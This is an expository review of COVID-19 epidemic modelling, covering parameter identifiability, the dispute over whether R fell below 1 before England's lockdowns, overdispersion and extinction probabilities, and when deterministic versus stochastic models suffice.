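| | Short periods | Long periods |
|---|---|---|
| Latent and infectious periods | 2 and 3 days | 5 and 7 days |
| R0 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Herd immunity threshold | 60% | 82% |
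| Share infected with no measures | 89% | 99.6% |
| R after a 70% cut in transmission | 0.74 | 1.69 |
| Share infected if the cut is permanent | Very few | 69% |

The ambiguity has a large effect on a projection with control measures but little effect on one without them, where the long periods add only 12% to the number infected. A 70% cut in transmission ends the epidemic in the first column, while in the second about 410,000 people die in a population of 66 million, at an IFR of 0.9%. More case counts would not help resolve the ambiguity until enough people were immune to slow growth. Contact tracing could help much sooner, because it shows how long people take to infect others.

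Models with different compartments can also fit real data about equally well but give very different values of R0. *A comparative study of compartmental models for COVID-19 transmission in Ontario, Canada* (Zhao and Wong, 2023) fitted several models to daily cases from January to June 2022. An SIR model had a typical error of 1,610 cases a day and an R0 of 0.69, while a model with added exposed and death compartments had a typical error of 1,614 and an R0 of 0.21. Neither R0 describes the virus, because both came from fitting a period in which cases mostly fell.

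### The same deaths from a mild or a severe virus

Early death counts left severity just as uncertain. In late March 2020 José Lourenço, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at the University of Oxford fitted a simple deterministic SIR model to the first deaths in Britain and Italy. They did not know what share of people was at risk of severe disease, so they tried several values. With a very small share, the model could fit the deaths even if at least half of the British population had already caught the virus.

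Some rough arithmetic shows how this is possible. Britain had reported 20 deaths by 14 March. People who die of COVID-19 do so about three weeks after catching it, and infections that double every three days grow 128-fold in three weeks. The 20 deaths are therefore compatible with all of the following:

| IFR | Infections three weeks earlier | Infections by 14 March | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
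| 0.9% | 2,200 | 280,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.09% | 22,000 | 2.8 million | 4% |
| 0.009% | 220,000 | 28 million | 43% |

The last row is somewhat too high, because growth slows once many people are immune. Each tenfold cut in the IFR requires an epidemic ten times larger, which at this growth rate means one that started only ten days earlier. Nobody knew the start date well enough to rule that out. An unchecked epidemic would cause about 500,000 deaths with the IFR in the first row and about 5,000 with the IFR in the last.

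Antibody surveys could settle the question, and the Oxford group called for them in the title of its paper. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, later used antibody tests on blood donors, together with hospital and death data, to estimate infections in England. They estimated that only 7.6% of people in the South West and 22.3% in London had been infected by 2 December 2020, and that the IFR was 1.00% at the start of the first wave. The versions of the Oxford model with very wide early infection were therefore wrong, although they had fitted the deaths. The model was about as simple as an epidemic model can be, and these versions of it were too optimistic.

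In India the ambiguity lasted much longer. In *A comparison of five epidemiological models for transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in India*, Purkayastha, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) ran one model with average IFRs of 0.1%, 0.4% and 1%. It fitted the data about equally well each time but gave different estimates of the number of infections. Across three different models, estimates of total infections by the end of October 2020 ranged from 37 million to 578 million, when India had reported 8.2 million cases. The highest estimate, with a 95% interval of 46 million to 1.1 billion, came from SAPHIRE, an extended SEIR model that used case counts but not deaths.

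### How many published models had this problem

In *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Massonis, Banga and Villaverde collected 36 model structures from 29 articles and analysed 255 versions of them. The versions differed in what data the modeller had and which parameters could change over time. For each version, they repeatedly differentiated the measured quantities and checked whether the results contained enough independent information to recover every unknown. The table gives the number of versions in which perfect data could determine each quantity.

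| Quantity | 98 SIR versions | 157 SEIR versions |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate | 59 (60%) | 101 (64%) |
| Recovery rate | 51 (52%) | 111 (71%) |
| Latent period | Not in the model | 145 (92%) |
| Number of susceptible people | 65 (66%) | 103 (66%) |

In roughly a third of the versions, no amount of data would have revealed the transmission rate. That figure is optimistic, because real data are noisy and stop at the present day. But the SEIR family did no worse than the SIR family, despite its extra compartment. The number of compartments matters less than which quantities a modeller can measure.

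Massonis and colleagues found that both parameters of the basic SIR model are identifiable if the data give the true number of infectious people. If the data give only an unknown fraction K of that number, the transmission rate β is no longer identifiable, because doubling the numbers of susceptible and infectious people while halving β and K produces exactly the same reported cases. Assuming that everyone was susceptible at the start resolves this ambiguity in principle, but in practice it helps only once immunity has begun to slow the epidemic. This is why the Oxford group could not rule out a mild virus.

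Another three-compartment model in the survey comes from *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?* (2020), in which Weston Roda and colleagues studied the outbreak in Wuhan. Infectious people leave their compartment at two separate rates, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Treating the model's five parameters as constant, Massonis and colleagues found only one identifiable. Roda and colleagues attributed the wide variation in predictions for Wuhan to non-identifiability. They also compared SIR with SEIR using a standard statistical score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. SIR scored much better on confirmed cases, which supports using it to describe those data but does not make its parameters identifiable or its long-term forecasts right.

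Letting a parameter vary over time can make a model more identifiable. When Massonis and colleagues allowed one of the two exit rates in the Wuhan model to change, the data could determine both exit rates and the transmission rate, because a constant rate cannot keep compensating for a changing one.

Removing compartments can help too. One model in the survey had six compartments and 16 parameters, and its original data covered only people in quarantine and isolation. Those data could determine five parameters and could not determine how many people were still susceptible. Massonis and colleagues tried three remedies, and each of them made the number of susceptible people recoverable:

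- Counting infectious people with symptoms as well raised the number of identifiable parameters from five to 11.
- Dropping the compartment for people without symptoms raised it to eight.
- Replacing six separate death rates with two left only three parameters unidentified.

The last two remedies make the model identifiable by assuming that every infected person has symptoms and that death rates do not differ, although neither assumption is true.

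Gallo and colleagues measured the practical version of the problem. They divided a model's variables into those that data measure, m, and hidden ones, h, such as the number of people without symptoms. They then calculated how strongly the measured curves respond to small changes in the parameters p, using a matrix M with entries

M_ij = ∫ (∂m/∂p_i)·(∂m/∂p_j) dt,

and a matrix H defined in the same way for the hidden curves. From these they derived three measures:

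- σ (unrelated to the σ in the SEIR equations) is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of M. It gives the response of the measured curves to the change in parameters that affects them least. A low value means that a large error in the parameters would go unnoticed.
- η is how far the hidden curves move under that same change. A high value means that the unnoticed error matters.
- μ is the largest possible ratio of movement in the hidden curves to movement in the measured ones.

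They tested these measures on a model with four compartments: susceptible, infectious with symptoms, infectious without symptoms, and recovered. The data covered only people who were infectious with symptoms and people who had recovered. Identifiability was best when 51% of new infections had no symptoms and worst at 86%, where changing the parameters by 30% hardly affected the measured curves but substantially changed the hidden ones. In another configuration σ was even lower, at 0.0096, so the data could barely determine the parameters. But η was only 0.012, which means the hidden curves were almost the same whichever parameter values one chose. Unidentifiable parameters are therefore a problem only if the quantity being forecast depends on them.

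Gallo and colleagues also fitted a nine-compartment model to Italian data from 24 February to 6 July 2020. The data covered four compartments (people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths) and left five hidden. Two fits had similar average errors, 898 and 938 people, on curves that reached tens of thousands. In the first fit, 12% of new infections had no symptoms, and there were almost no undetected infectious people without symptoms at any time. In the second, 45% of new infections had no symptoms, and the number of undetected infectious people without symptoms peaked at about 25,000. A government deciding whether to test people without symptoms would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two fits.

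Of the two fits, the one with the slightly smaller error probably described the disease less well. Gallo and colleagues obtained the other by using outside evidence to restrict the share of infected people without symptoms to between 30% and 50%. They prove that fixing a parameter from outside evidence, or measuring one more compartment, never makes the remaining parameters harder to determine, as measured by their σ. A wrong outside value, however, reduces the model's uncertainty without making it more accurate.

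When no outside evidence is available, modellers can at least show the whole range of possibilities. Mena and colleagues did this for Mexico City. They used a deterministic model but produced a probability distribution as their forecast, by generating the epidemic curves for all the parameter values compatible with data up to 29 April 2020 instead of only the best fit. They proposed that hospitals plan for the worst of these curves.

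### Whether lockdown brought R below 1 in England

The most consequential dispute about a large compartmental model concerns Knock and colleagues' analysis of England, which their group at Imperial College London first released in 2020 as its Report 41. Their model extends the SEIR model and includes chance. It divides the population of each of seven regions into 19 classes: 17 age groups, care-home residents and care-home workers. The first version had 36 states for each class, or 684 per region, most of them for stages of hospital treatment and testing.

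The published paper concludes that, of the measures England tried in 2020, only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. It also estimates that first-wave deaths in England would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400) if the first lockdown, announced on 23 March, had come a week earlier, and risen to 132,800 (95% interval 91,900 to 180,700) if it had come a week later.

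The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the model in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021) to find out how far these conclusions depended on its assumptions. They kept nearly all of its compartments and objected mainly to one small component, a function that multiplies contact rates to represent restrictions, weather and anything else that affects transmission. Knock and colleagues had drawn it as a series of straight lines that could change slope on only 12 dates, all connected with government announcements or measures. In March 2020 those dates were the 16th, 23rd and 25th. The slope could not change on the 13th, when people with symptoms began to isolate, or on the 20th, when schools and pubs closed. If transmission fell quickly in the days before lockdown and then levelled off, the model could not represent it.

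Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve that had 80 coefficients and could bend on any date. This change alone lowered the estimate of R on the eve of lockdown from well above 1 to about 1. They then corrected two delays, raising the time from infection to symptoms from 4.6 to 5.8 days, based on a review of several studies. They raised the time from symptoms to hospital from four to 6.5 days, because the four days in the cited source was a median and the model needed a mean. Together, the corrections lengthen the time from infection to hospital from 8.6 to 12.3 days, so the infections behind each day's admissions must have happened almost four days earlier than the original model assumed.

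With all the changes, R in England as a whole was probably below 1 some days before both the March and November lockdowns.

The Imperial model was detailed in the wrong place. It followed patients through several kinds of ward but described the behaviour of the whole population with a few straight lines, and its main conclusion depended on those lines. The usual complaint about large models, that they have too many adjustable parameters, does not apply here, because the model had 26 and Wood and Wit improved it by adding dozens more. Neglect of chance cannot explain Imperial's result either, since the Imperial model included chance, whereas Wood and Wit's version was deterministic.

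Some of the detail was also based on little data. The contact rates between age groups came from a survey in which 1,011 British people recorded their contacts for one day. Only seven were aged 75 to 80 and none was older, although the oldest people were the most likely to die. The first version of the model also assumed very large random variation in the death counts. For a day with 200 expected deaths, the standard deviation was about 140, compared with 14 for independent random events. Wood and Wit argue that this gave the data too little weight relative to the prior assumptions.

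Independent evidence supports Wood and Wit's timing. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun implied that infections peaked about nine days before the first lockdown and that R fell below 1 about four days before it. That method depends on people's memories but not on the model's compartments. Wood's separate reconstruction of infections from death records gave a similar result. Wood and Wit's own fit was imperfect, especially in the two northern regions. A smooth curve can also make a sudden drop seem to begin too early. They tested for this by making the curve much less smooth, and the result held.

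Wood and Wit think it is impossible to establish what brought R below 1, because several measures followed one another within three weeks, people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily, and there was no random testing at the time. They accept that lockdown reduced transmission further, but they think that its additional effect has probably been greatly overstated and that it is hard to argue that lockdown was needed to bring R below 1.

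The published version of the Imperial paper appeared in July 2021 and did not mention Wood and Wit's work, although it made some of the same changes. It shortened the time between one infection and the next, and estimated the random variation instead of assuming it. In the new results, R in London was below 1 before lockdown, and R in the other regions was slightly lower than in the earlier version. But the paper kept the straight lines, the two disputed delays and its main conclusions. Knock and colleagues point out that other British studies also found that only lockdowns reliably brought R below 1.

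In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That number almost certainly comes from Knock and colleagues' model, because it is exactly the difference between their figures of 48,600 and 25,600, and their paper is one of the Inquiry's exhibits.

Wood and Wit argue that the model cannot support such an estimate. It does not separate the effect of lockdown from those of earlier measures, voluntary caution or the weather, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of changing only the lockdown date. Acting earlier would still have made a difference. Infections were growing exponentially in early March, and bringing forward everything that reduced contacts, including voluntary changes, would have prevented many deaths. But the 23,000 figure attributes the benefit to a lockdown order, and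 its interval of roughly 10,000 to 33,000 is valid only if the model is right about what the order did.

### Whether extra compartments raise the death toll

There is little mathematical support for the idea that added compartments systematically inflated projections, including the alarming totals of March 2020. In a model where everyone mixes evenly, the final size of the epidemic depends only on R0. Adding an exposed stage, a hospital stage or a second kind of infectious person doesn't change the final size as long as R0 stays the same.

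In an ordinary compartmental model, someone who became infectious an hour ago is as likely to recover today as someone who has been infectious for a week. To make the timing more realistic, modellers can replace one compartment with a chain of n shorter ones, each lasting on average 1/n as long as the original. *Revisiting the Linear Chain Trick in epidemiological models* reports that this too has no effect on the final size of the epidemic, but substantially changes the size and date of the peak and how infections respond when contacts change. The difference would matter to a hospital manager, but it would not alter the total number of deaths unless hospitals ran out of room.

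Splitting the latent period into several steps slightly raises the R0 that a modeller infers from the growth rate. With n steps, the first factor in the formula for R0 becomes (1 + r·latent period/n)^n. For a three-day doubling time, a latent period of two days and an infectious period of three, using four steps instead of one raises R0 from 2.5 to 2.6. The share of the population infected without measures rises from 89% to 91%, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the IFR. As with any change in R0, the effect is larger when measures hold R close to 1.

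Other compartments can lower projected deaths. Suppose a modeller knows the death rate among people with symptoms and adds a compartment for those without. Gallo and colleagues' two Italian fits put the share of infections without symptoms at 12% and 45%. The infection fatality rate (IFR) would be 88% of the known death rate with the first figure and 55% with the second, so switching from the first to the second would cut projected deaths in an unchecked epidemic by more than a third. Adding age groups can raise or lower projected deaths. Knock and colleagues estimated an initial IFR of 0.63% for London and 1.00% for England, partly because Londoners are younger. A model that applied the national figure everywhere would overstate deaths in London and understate them in older regions.

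Comparisons with real data do not show that larger models give more pessimistic forecasts either. Purkayastha and colleagues fitted their five models to Indian data up to 15 October 2020 and compared the forecasts with reported figures up to 31 December. India had reported 10.3 million cases by then.

| Model | Type | Forecast of reported cases, in millions (95% interval) | Average error for deaths |
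|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fitted curve | 13.3 (12.8 to 13.9) | No forecast |
| eSIR | SIR with random variation | 14.9 (9.9 to 21.8) | 8.9% |
| SAPHIRE | Extended SEIR | 9.3 (8.2 to 10.4) | No forecast |
| SEIR-fansy | Extended SEIR with imperfect testing | 11.0 (10.6 to 11.4) | 4.7% |
| Imperial model | Infections inferred from deaths | No forecast | 0.8% |

The two simplest models overestimated cases most. Of the three that forecast deaths, eSIR was the simplest and overestimated them most, while the Imperial model slightly underestimated them. eSIR projected that active cases in India would rise during these weeks, but they fell. The comparison covers only one country and one period, and it uses reported deaths, which SEIR-fansy estimated at about a third of the true number. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adding compartments raises forecasts.

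Zhao and Wong compared how well models fit past cases in Ontario, not how well they forecast. The largest existing model they tried, with 69 parameters, had a typical error of 3,558 cases a day, more than twice that of plain SIR. Their own detailed model did best, with an error of 837. The difference came mostly from the sources of the parameters. The 69-parameter model used values from earlier studies, some of which no longer suited the Omicron variant. Zhao and Wong instead used the Ontario data to estimate the shares of infections without symptoms and of cases detected, separately for each phase of reopening. This gave their model many more ways to match the curve than SIR had, so its better fit is weak evidence that it would forecast better. A small SIR model with separate groups for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, whose parameters were all borrowed, did worst, with an error of more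 than 270,000 cases a day.

The effect of added compartments on uncertainty is clearer, and depends on how the modeller sets the new parameters. Estimating them all from limited data usually produces a wide range of forecasts. Fixing them at assumed values narrows the range, but only by leaving out the uncertainty about those values. Among the models compared for India, SEIR-fansy had the narrowest intervals, and its developers had fixed most of its parameters. Its interval for reported cases at the end of December, 10.6 to 11.4 million, missed the actual figure of 10.3 million. The much wider interval from eSIR contained that figure, although its central forecast was 4.6 million too high.

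## What is lost when chance is averaged out

Chance would make an epidemic hard to forecast even if modellers knew every parameter exactly. An infectious person may spend the week at home or go to a crowded party, and may infect nobody or twenty people. This individual luck largely averages out once thousands of people are infectious. Unpredictable changes in the whole population's transmission rate, for example when the weather turns cold or a government reopens bars, do not average out, because they affect everyone.

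### The chance that an outbreak dies out

Researchers usually study individual luck with a branching process. It starts with one infected person, who infects a random number of others. Each of them infects a random number of people, independently of the rest, and so on. The model is a good approximation early in an epidemic, when hardly anyone is immune.

A branching process needs a probability distribution for the number of people each case infects. If all cases were equally infectious and infections happened independently, that number would follow a Poisson distribution. With an R0 of 2.5, about 8% of cases would then infect nobody and only about 1% would infect more than six people.

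Contact tracers studying SARS in 2003 found that transmission was much more uneven, with a few people infecting unusually large numbers of others. Epidemiologists describe such patterns with a negative binomial distribution. Each case has its own expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R0 and shape k, and the actual number is drawn from a Poisson distribution with that expected value. The variance is R0 + R0²/k, so a small k, known as the dispersion parameter, means very uneven transmission. With an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.1, about 72% of cases infect nobody, and the standard deviation is about 8.

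Let q be the probability that an outbreak started by one person eventually dies out. If that person infects n people, all n of the resulting chains must die out, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging qⁿ over the negative binomial distribution gives

q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

This equation always has the solution q = 1, but when R0 is above 1 it also has a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability. You can find it by starting with q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result back into the equation. For an R0 of 2.5, q is 0.11 if the number of secondary cases is Poisson, 0.40 if k is 1 and 0.86 if k is 0.1.

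The deterministic SIR model has no equivalent of q, because any R0 above 1 guarantees an epidemic. The simplest stochastic SIR model corresponds to k = 1, so the equation reduces to q = 1/R0, the figure that Krapivsky and Redner give. If real transmission is as uneven as a k of 0.1 implies, a stochastic SIR model that treats everyone alike underestimates how often outbreaks die out.

### How unevenly people spread COVID-19

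*Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) provided an early estimate of k by comparing countries' imported and locally acquired cases, which the World Health Organization had published on 27 February 2020. Italy had 3 imported cases and 121 known local ones, while the UK had 12 imported cases and 1 local one. For an R0 of 2.5, the paper estimated k at 0.1, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.2. At that value, about 10% of cases cause 80% of transmission.

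Most of the 43 countries in the analysis had continuing outbreaks, so their totals gave only a lower limit on how large each outbreak would become. Cases had stopped in seven countries. Six of these had imported 11 cases between them and reported no local infections. If the number of people infected by each imported case followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.5, the chance of no local infections would be about one in a trillion. Under a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and a dispersion parameter k of 0.1, it is about 3%.

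Quarantine of travellers or missed local cases could produce the same pattern, and Endo and colleagues tested both explanations. Their estimate of k rose slightly when they assumed that imported cases were less likely to transmit, and their simulations suggested that under-reporting was unlikely to have made the estimate too low. But their data constrained R0 only loosely, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 12.

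Contact tracing in the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave a much higher k of 0.58. Endo and colleagues suggest that tracing may have missed superspreading events, which would make transmission look more even than it was. Later estimates vary even more. A systematic review, *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19*, found 45 estimates for COVID-19, ranging from 0.009 in the United States to 4.998 in Israel. The Israeli estimate had a 95% interval from 0.003 to infinity, so it is almost uninformative. Of the 27 estimates based on whole study populations, 22 were below 1.

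The evidence for uneven transmission is therefore strong, but the exact value of k is uncertain. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites another review that puts the share of people responsible for 80% of infections between 1% and 38%.

### One introduction and fifty

A small k makes each introduction of the virus likely to fail, but a country with many travellers has many introductions. If introductions are independent and each fails with probability q, the probability that all m of them fail is q^m. The table gives this probability for an R0 of 2.5.

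| Secondary cases | 1 introduction | 5 introductions | 10 introductions | 50 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.11 | 0.00001 | Negligible | Negligible |
| k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Negligible |
| k = 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.002 | Negligible |
| k = 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.000001 |
| k = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.0005 |
| k = 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

If k is 0.1, a village that the virus reaches once will probably escape an outbreak, at least until another infected visitor arrives, but a country that it reaches 50 times has only about a 1 in 1,800 probability of escaping. Chance can therefore explain why one town had an outbreak in February 2020 and its neighbour did not, but it cannot explain why one projection for a whole country gave a hundred times as many deaths as another.

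Chance also affects timing. Suppose 100 people each bring the virus to a different town. The average chain of infection has about 98 new infections in its fifth generation, the same number a deterministic calculation gives. With a k of 0.1, however, about 86 of the chains have died out by then, and the other 14 or so average about 680 new infections each. In the towns where the virus takes hold, the epidemic therefore runs about two generations ahead of the deterministic curve, or about two weeks at the 6.5 days per generation used in Report 9.

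Once an outbreak has taken off, chance has little effect on its final size. *Data Forecasts of the Epidemic COVID-19 by Deterministic and Stochastic Time-Dependent Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calculated the distribution of outbreak sizes after a single introduction into a population with no immunity. With constant transmission rates, the distribution had two peaks, one for outbreaks that died out and one for outbreaks that infected most people. With transmission rates based on US data from summer 2022, a large outbreak infected around 95% of the population.

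The width of that upper peak depends on population size. If n people are infectious, R0 is 2.5 and k is 0.1, the standard deviation of the number they infect is 3.2/√n times the average. That is 32% of the average for 100 infectious people, 3% for 10,000 and 0.3% for a million. In a well-mixed population of 66 million, chance differences between individuals would typically change a projection of 500,000 deaths by about a thousand. CovidSim's results varied more, by around 5% between random seeds, but its population was not well mixed and those runs included control measures.

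### What early case counts reveal

Washington State reported the first known US case on 21 January 2020 but identified no others until 19 February. By 2 March it had 18. Nobody could tell at the time whether these cases came from one chain of transmission or several introductions, or whether the outbreak would last.

In *Predicting the diversity of early epidemic spread on networks*, Andrea Allen and colleagues studied how much one can learn from such small numbers. They calculated the probability of every possible total number of cases after each generation, then checked the results against 75,000 simulated outbreaks. They used two kinds of contact network. In one, people had similar numbers of contacts and R0 was 2.0. In the other, a few people had many more contacts than the rest and R0 was 2.44.

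Many outbreaks on both networks died out early. If an outbreak reached its sixth generation, any total between 50 and 500 cases was almost equally likely. The average, which is what a deterministic model would track, was about 130 cases on the even network and 210 on the uneven one, but many outbreaks were far from it. The virus, the population and the transmission probability were the same in every run, yet a modeller who saw 50 cases and one who saw 500 could draw very different conclusions about the disease.

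The results were so similar on the two networks that Allen and colleagues conclude early outbreaks are hard to interpret more because transmission is random than because people's contacts differ. But the spread in secondary cases on their uneven network corresponds to a k of about 0.4, which is much less uneven than Endo and colleagues estimated for COVID-19. Allen and colleagues' conclusion also concerns only the range of sizes among early outbreaks. Whether an outbreak survives at all depends heavily on unevenness, as the extinction probabilities of 0.11 and 0.86 show.

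Allen and colleagues then calculated the chance that an outbreak would survive, given the number of cases so far. For 16 cases after four generations, roughly the situation in Washington, the chance was close to 50% with early estimates of R0 and k for COVID-19. In most US states, the estimated chance of survival rose from below 20% to above 80% within two weeks. It rose because each additional case made it less likely that every chain would die out, not because the virus had become more contagious. They used reported counts, which missed many infections, and present these figures as an illustration, not a test of their method.

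A slow start is weak evidence that an epidemic will stay small. In early 2020, a low case count could mean that R0 was low, that a few chains of transmission had died out by chance, or that testing had missed most infections, and it was impossible to tell which from the count alone.

### When the transmission rate varies at random

Individual luck matters less as an epidemic grows, but random changes in the transmission rate can matter more. In Krapivsky and Redner's very simple model of such changes, an epidemic starts with one case and a reproduction number of 2.5. After each round of infection, society tightens its precautions, which multiplies the reproduction number by a random factor between 0.9 and 1, an average reduction of 5%. The epidemic effectively ends when the reproduction number reaches 1.

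In five million runs of this model, the epidemic most often took about 18 rounds to end, and the most common size was around 10,000 infections. But some runs produced only a few thousand infections and others more than ten million, although every run had the same starting point and policy.

The reason is that the effects accumulate. If the reproduction number happens to fall by only 1% in the first round, it is higher in every later round too, and each round multiplies the number of cases. Holding the reduction constant shows how sensitive the result is:

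| Reduction in each round | Rounds until the reproduction number is 1 or less | New infections in the largest round |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15 | 1,400 |
| 5% | 18 | 5,700 |
| 4% | 23 | 46,000 |

Changing the reduction by one percentage point can make the largest round about eight times bigger. When Krapivsky and Redner halved the average reduction to 2.5%, the epidemic lasted about twice as long but typically infected 7,000 times as many people.

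The extreme sizes in the original simulation were rare. In Krapivsky and Redner's graph of the results, the probability scale goes down to one in a million. A rough calculation suggests that about 95% of runs ended within a factor of 10 to 15 of the middle value. That range is still more than a hundredfold, much wider than individual luck could produce in a large epidemic.

They also modelled a vacillating policy, in which society tightens precautions while the reproduction number is above 1 and relaxes them when it falls below 1. During relaxation, the reproduction number changes by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.2. In a typical run, the epidemic lasted about 400 rounds, or about seven years at 6.5 days per round. The most common size was about 300,000 infections, but sizes typically ranged from 10,000 to 100 million.

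These numbers are not estimates for COVID-19. Immunity never slows the epidemic in this model, so with the weaker precautions some runs infected up to a trillion people, more than a hundred times the world's population. Krapivsky and Redner also assumed the size of the random changes rather than measuring it. They say that the model has little connection to the real processes of transmission and behaviour, and that some forecasting models were useful early in the pandemic. They also warn against taking their results as a reason to ignore public-health measures.

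The model does show that small, lasting differences in how people respond can change an epidemic's size enormously. This is a good argument against publishing a single trajectory, but a weaker one against deterministic equations, because a modeller could show much of the same uncertainty by running a deterministic model with reductions of 4%, 5% and 6%. The hard part is knowing how widely to vary the reduction, and modellers face the same problem with a stochastic model.

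### Why some forecast intervals were too narrow

Deterministic models can produce misleadingly narrow intervals, especially when modellers fit them to cumulative case counts. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They used a stochastic model with an R0 of 1.4 to generate 1,500 artificial 39-week outbreaks, then fitted a deterministic model to each and calculated a 99% interval for R0.

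A correct 99% interval should contain the true value 99 times out of 100. When the model was fitted to cumulative counts, the intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The estimates of R0 were about right on average, but the intervals around them were far too narrow.

The problem arises partly because errors carry forward in a running total. If a clinic reports ten cases too many in week 3, the cumulative totals for that week and every later week are ten too high, whereas only one weekly figure is wrong. Standard fitting methods treat each total as an independent measurement, so they count the same information many times. A running total is also much smoother than the weekly figures, which makes the data look more precise than they are.

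In a deterministic model, the epidemic follows a smooth course and all the scatter in the data comes from measurement error. Its forecast range widens too slowly because the model leaves out the random events that will occur before the forecast date.

King and colleagues separated the two problems by fitting both kinds of model to both kinds of data. These are their results for Liberia:

| Model | Data | Estimate of R0 (95% interval) |
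|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Weekly cases | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.2) |
| Deterministic | Weekly cases | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.2) |
| Stochastic | Cumulative cases | 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) |
| Deterministic | Cumulative cases | 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) |

In this example, the intervals for R0 differ entirely because of the choice of data, not the choice of model. Critics who blame determinism for overconfident estimates may therefore be mistaken. King and colleagues still recommend stochastic models for most purposes, because a forecast also needs to include future random events.

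Simulations from a stochastic model can also reveal the model's faults. When King and colleagues simulated outbreaks from their fitted model, the case counts for Guinea and Liberia varied more from week to week than the real ones did. They concluded that the model's basic assumptions probably did not suit those outbreaks. They also showed that computing time was no longer a good reason to avoid stochastic models, since all the calculations for their main comparison took under four hours on a cluster of 100 processors.

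### Why turning points are hard to forecast

In spring 2020 governments wanted to know when infections would peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody could have given them a precise date. They studied Spain with a deterministic SIR model that had one extra compartment, for susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at a daily rate a and leave it at a rate b, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. In the long run a share b/(a + b) of susceptible people remains outside. Confinement can therefore end the epidemic without widespread immunity only if

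R0·b/(a + b) < 1.

Above that threshold, confinement slows the epidemic but does not stop it. The two situations are hard to tell apart from the curve of cases, which bends in much the same way in both because growth slows as people enter confinement. The table uses parameter values from the Spanish fit to compare two rates of leaving confinement. It gives active cases as a multiple of the number on the day confinement began.

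| Days since confinement began | 0.7% leave each day | 0.2% leave each day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 76 | 71 |
| 62 | 920 | 340 |
| 120 | 3,600 | 250 |

After 18 days the two epidemics differ by about 7%, which is easy to miss in noisy case reports. Cases in the right-hand column peak around day 62 and then fall, while those in the left-hand column keep rising and are over 14 times as high by day 120.

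Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spanish data up to 29 March, 18 days after schools closed. They made projections with the whole range of parameters compatible with the data, not just the best-fitting ones. Confinement led to a peak in 26% of the projections and only slowed the epidemic in the rest. Cases peaked around 18 April. This does not prove the forecast wrong, because the model assumed that measures would stay the same, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March.

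The percentages should be read with caution because the fitted values imply an R0 of about 20 and an average of 48 days as an active case, neither of which is realistic for COVID-19. These values describe how cases entered and left the official list, and Castro and colleagues accept that such parameters have no direct biological meaning. The argument about the threshold does not depend on the exact values.

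Castro and colleagues also tested whether better data would help, by fitting the model to artificial data with no errors or gaps. The parameters used to generate the data ruled out a peak through confinement, but the fitted model still gave a 3% chance of one, and the range of possible trajectories remained wide. They take this as evidence that the limits on prediction are inherent. But 3% is much closer to the right answer than 26%, so perfect data mostly settled whether cases would peak, though it helped much less in predicting how many there would be.

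The end of the wave was hard to forecast even after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 were spread over about three months, centred on the end of October 2020.

Castro and colleagues' model is deterministic, so this uncertainty comes from small differences in parameters, whose effects grow exponentially, and not from individual luck. Replacing their equations with a stochastic simulation would have widened the range further without making the date of the peak easier to predict.

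### When a deterministic model is good enough

According to *Modeling COVID-19 dynamics in Illinois under non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Wong, Weiner and colleagues, 2020), a deterministic model is generally justified when the number of people in each group is much larger than one and changes little, in relative terms, from day to day. The model then closely follows the average course of a large epidemic. By this standard, a modeller has used the model outside its range if its epidemic continues with a fraction of an infectious person, because a real outbreak that small might well have ended.

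Wong and colleagues had enough cases in Chicago for deterministic equations to work well, but so few in some rural areas that they had to combine those areas into larger regions. They accepted that a few of their estimates were at the limit of what a deterministic model could support.

Like Mena and colleagues' forecast for Mexico City, the Illinois model's forecast was a probability distribution rather than a single trajectory. It was built from many sets of parameter values that agreed with earlier studies and with local data on deaths and hospital beds. One parameter was the date the epidemic began with ten infections. Estimating that date from the data lets a deterministic model account for much of the effect of chance on early timing, because an outbreak that happened to grow quickly at first looks like one that began earlier.

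For short forecasts in a large population, leaving out individual luck may add very little error. Chen and colleagues used a deterministic model to forecast active US cases for ten days in August 2022, updating its transmission and recovery rates from the previous 40 days of data. The error was within 3% after five days and 7% after ten. This was a single test when the United States had a very large number of cases, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would do in a small town or at the start of an outbreak.

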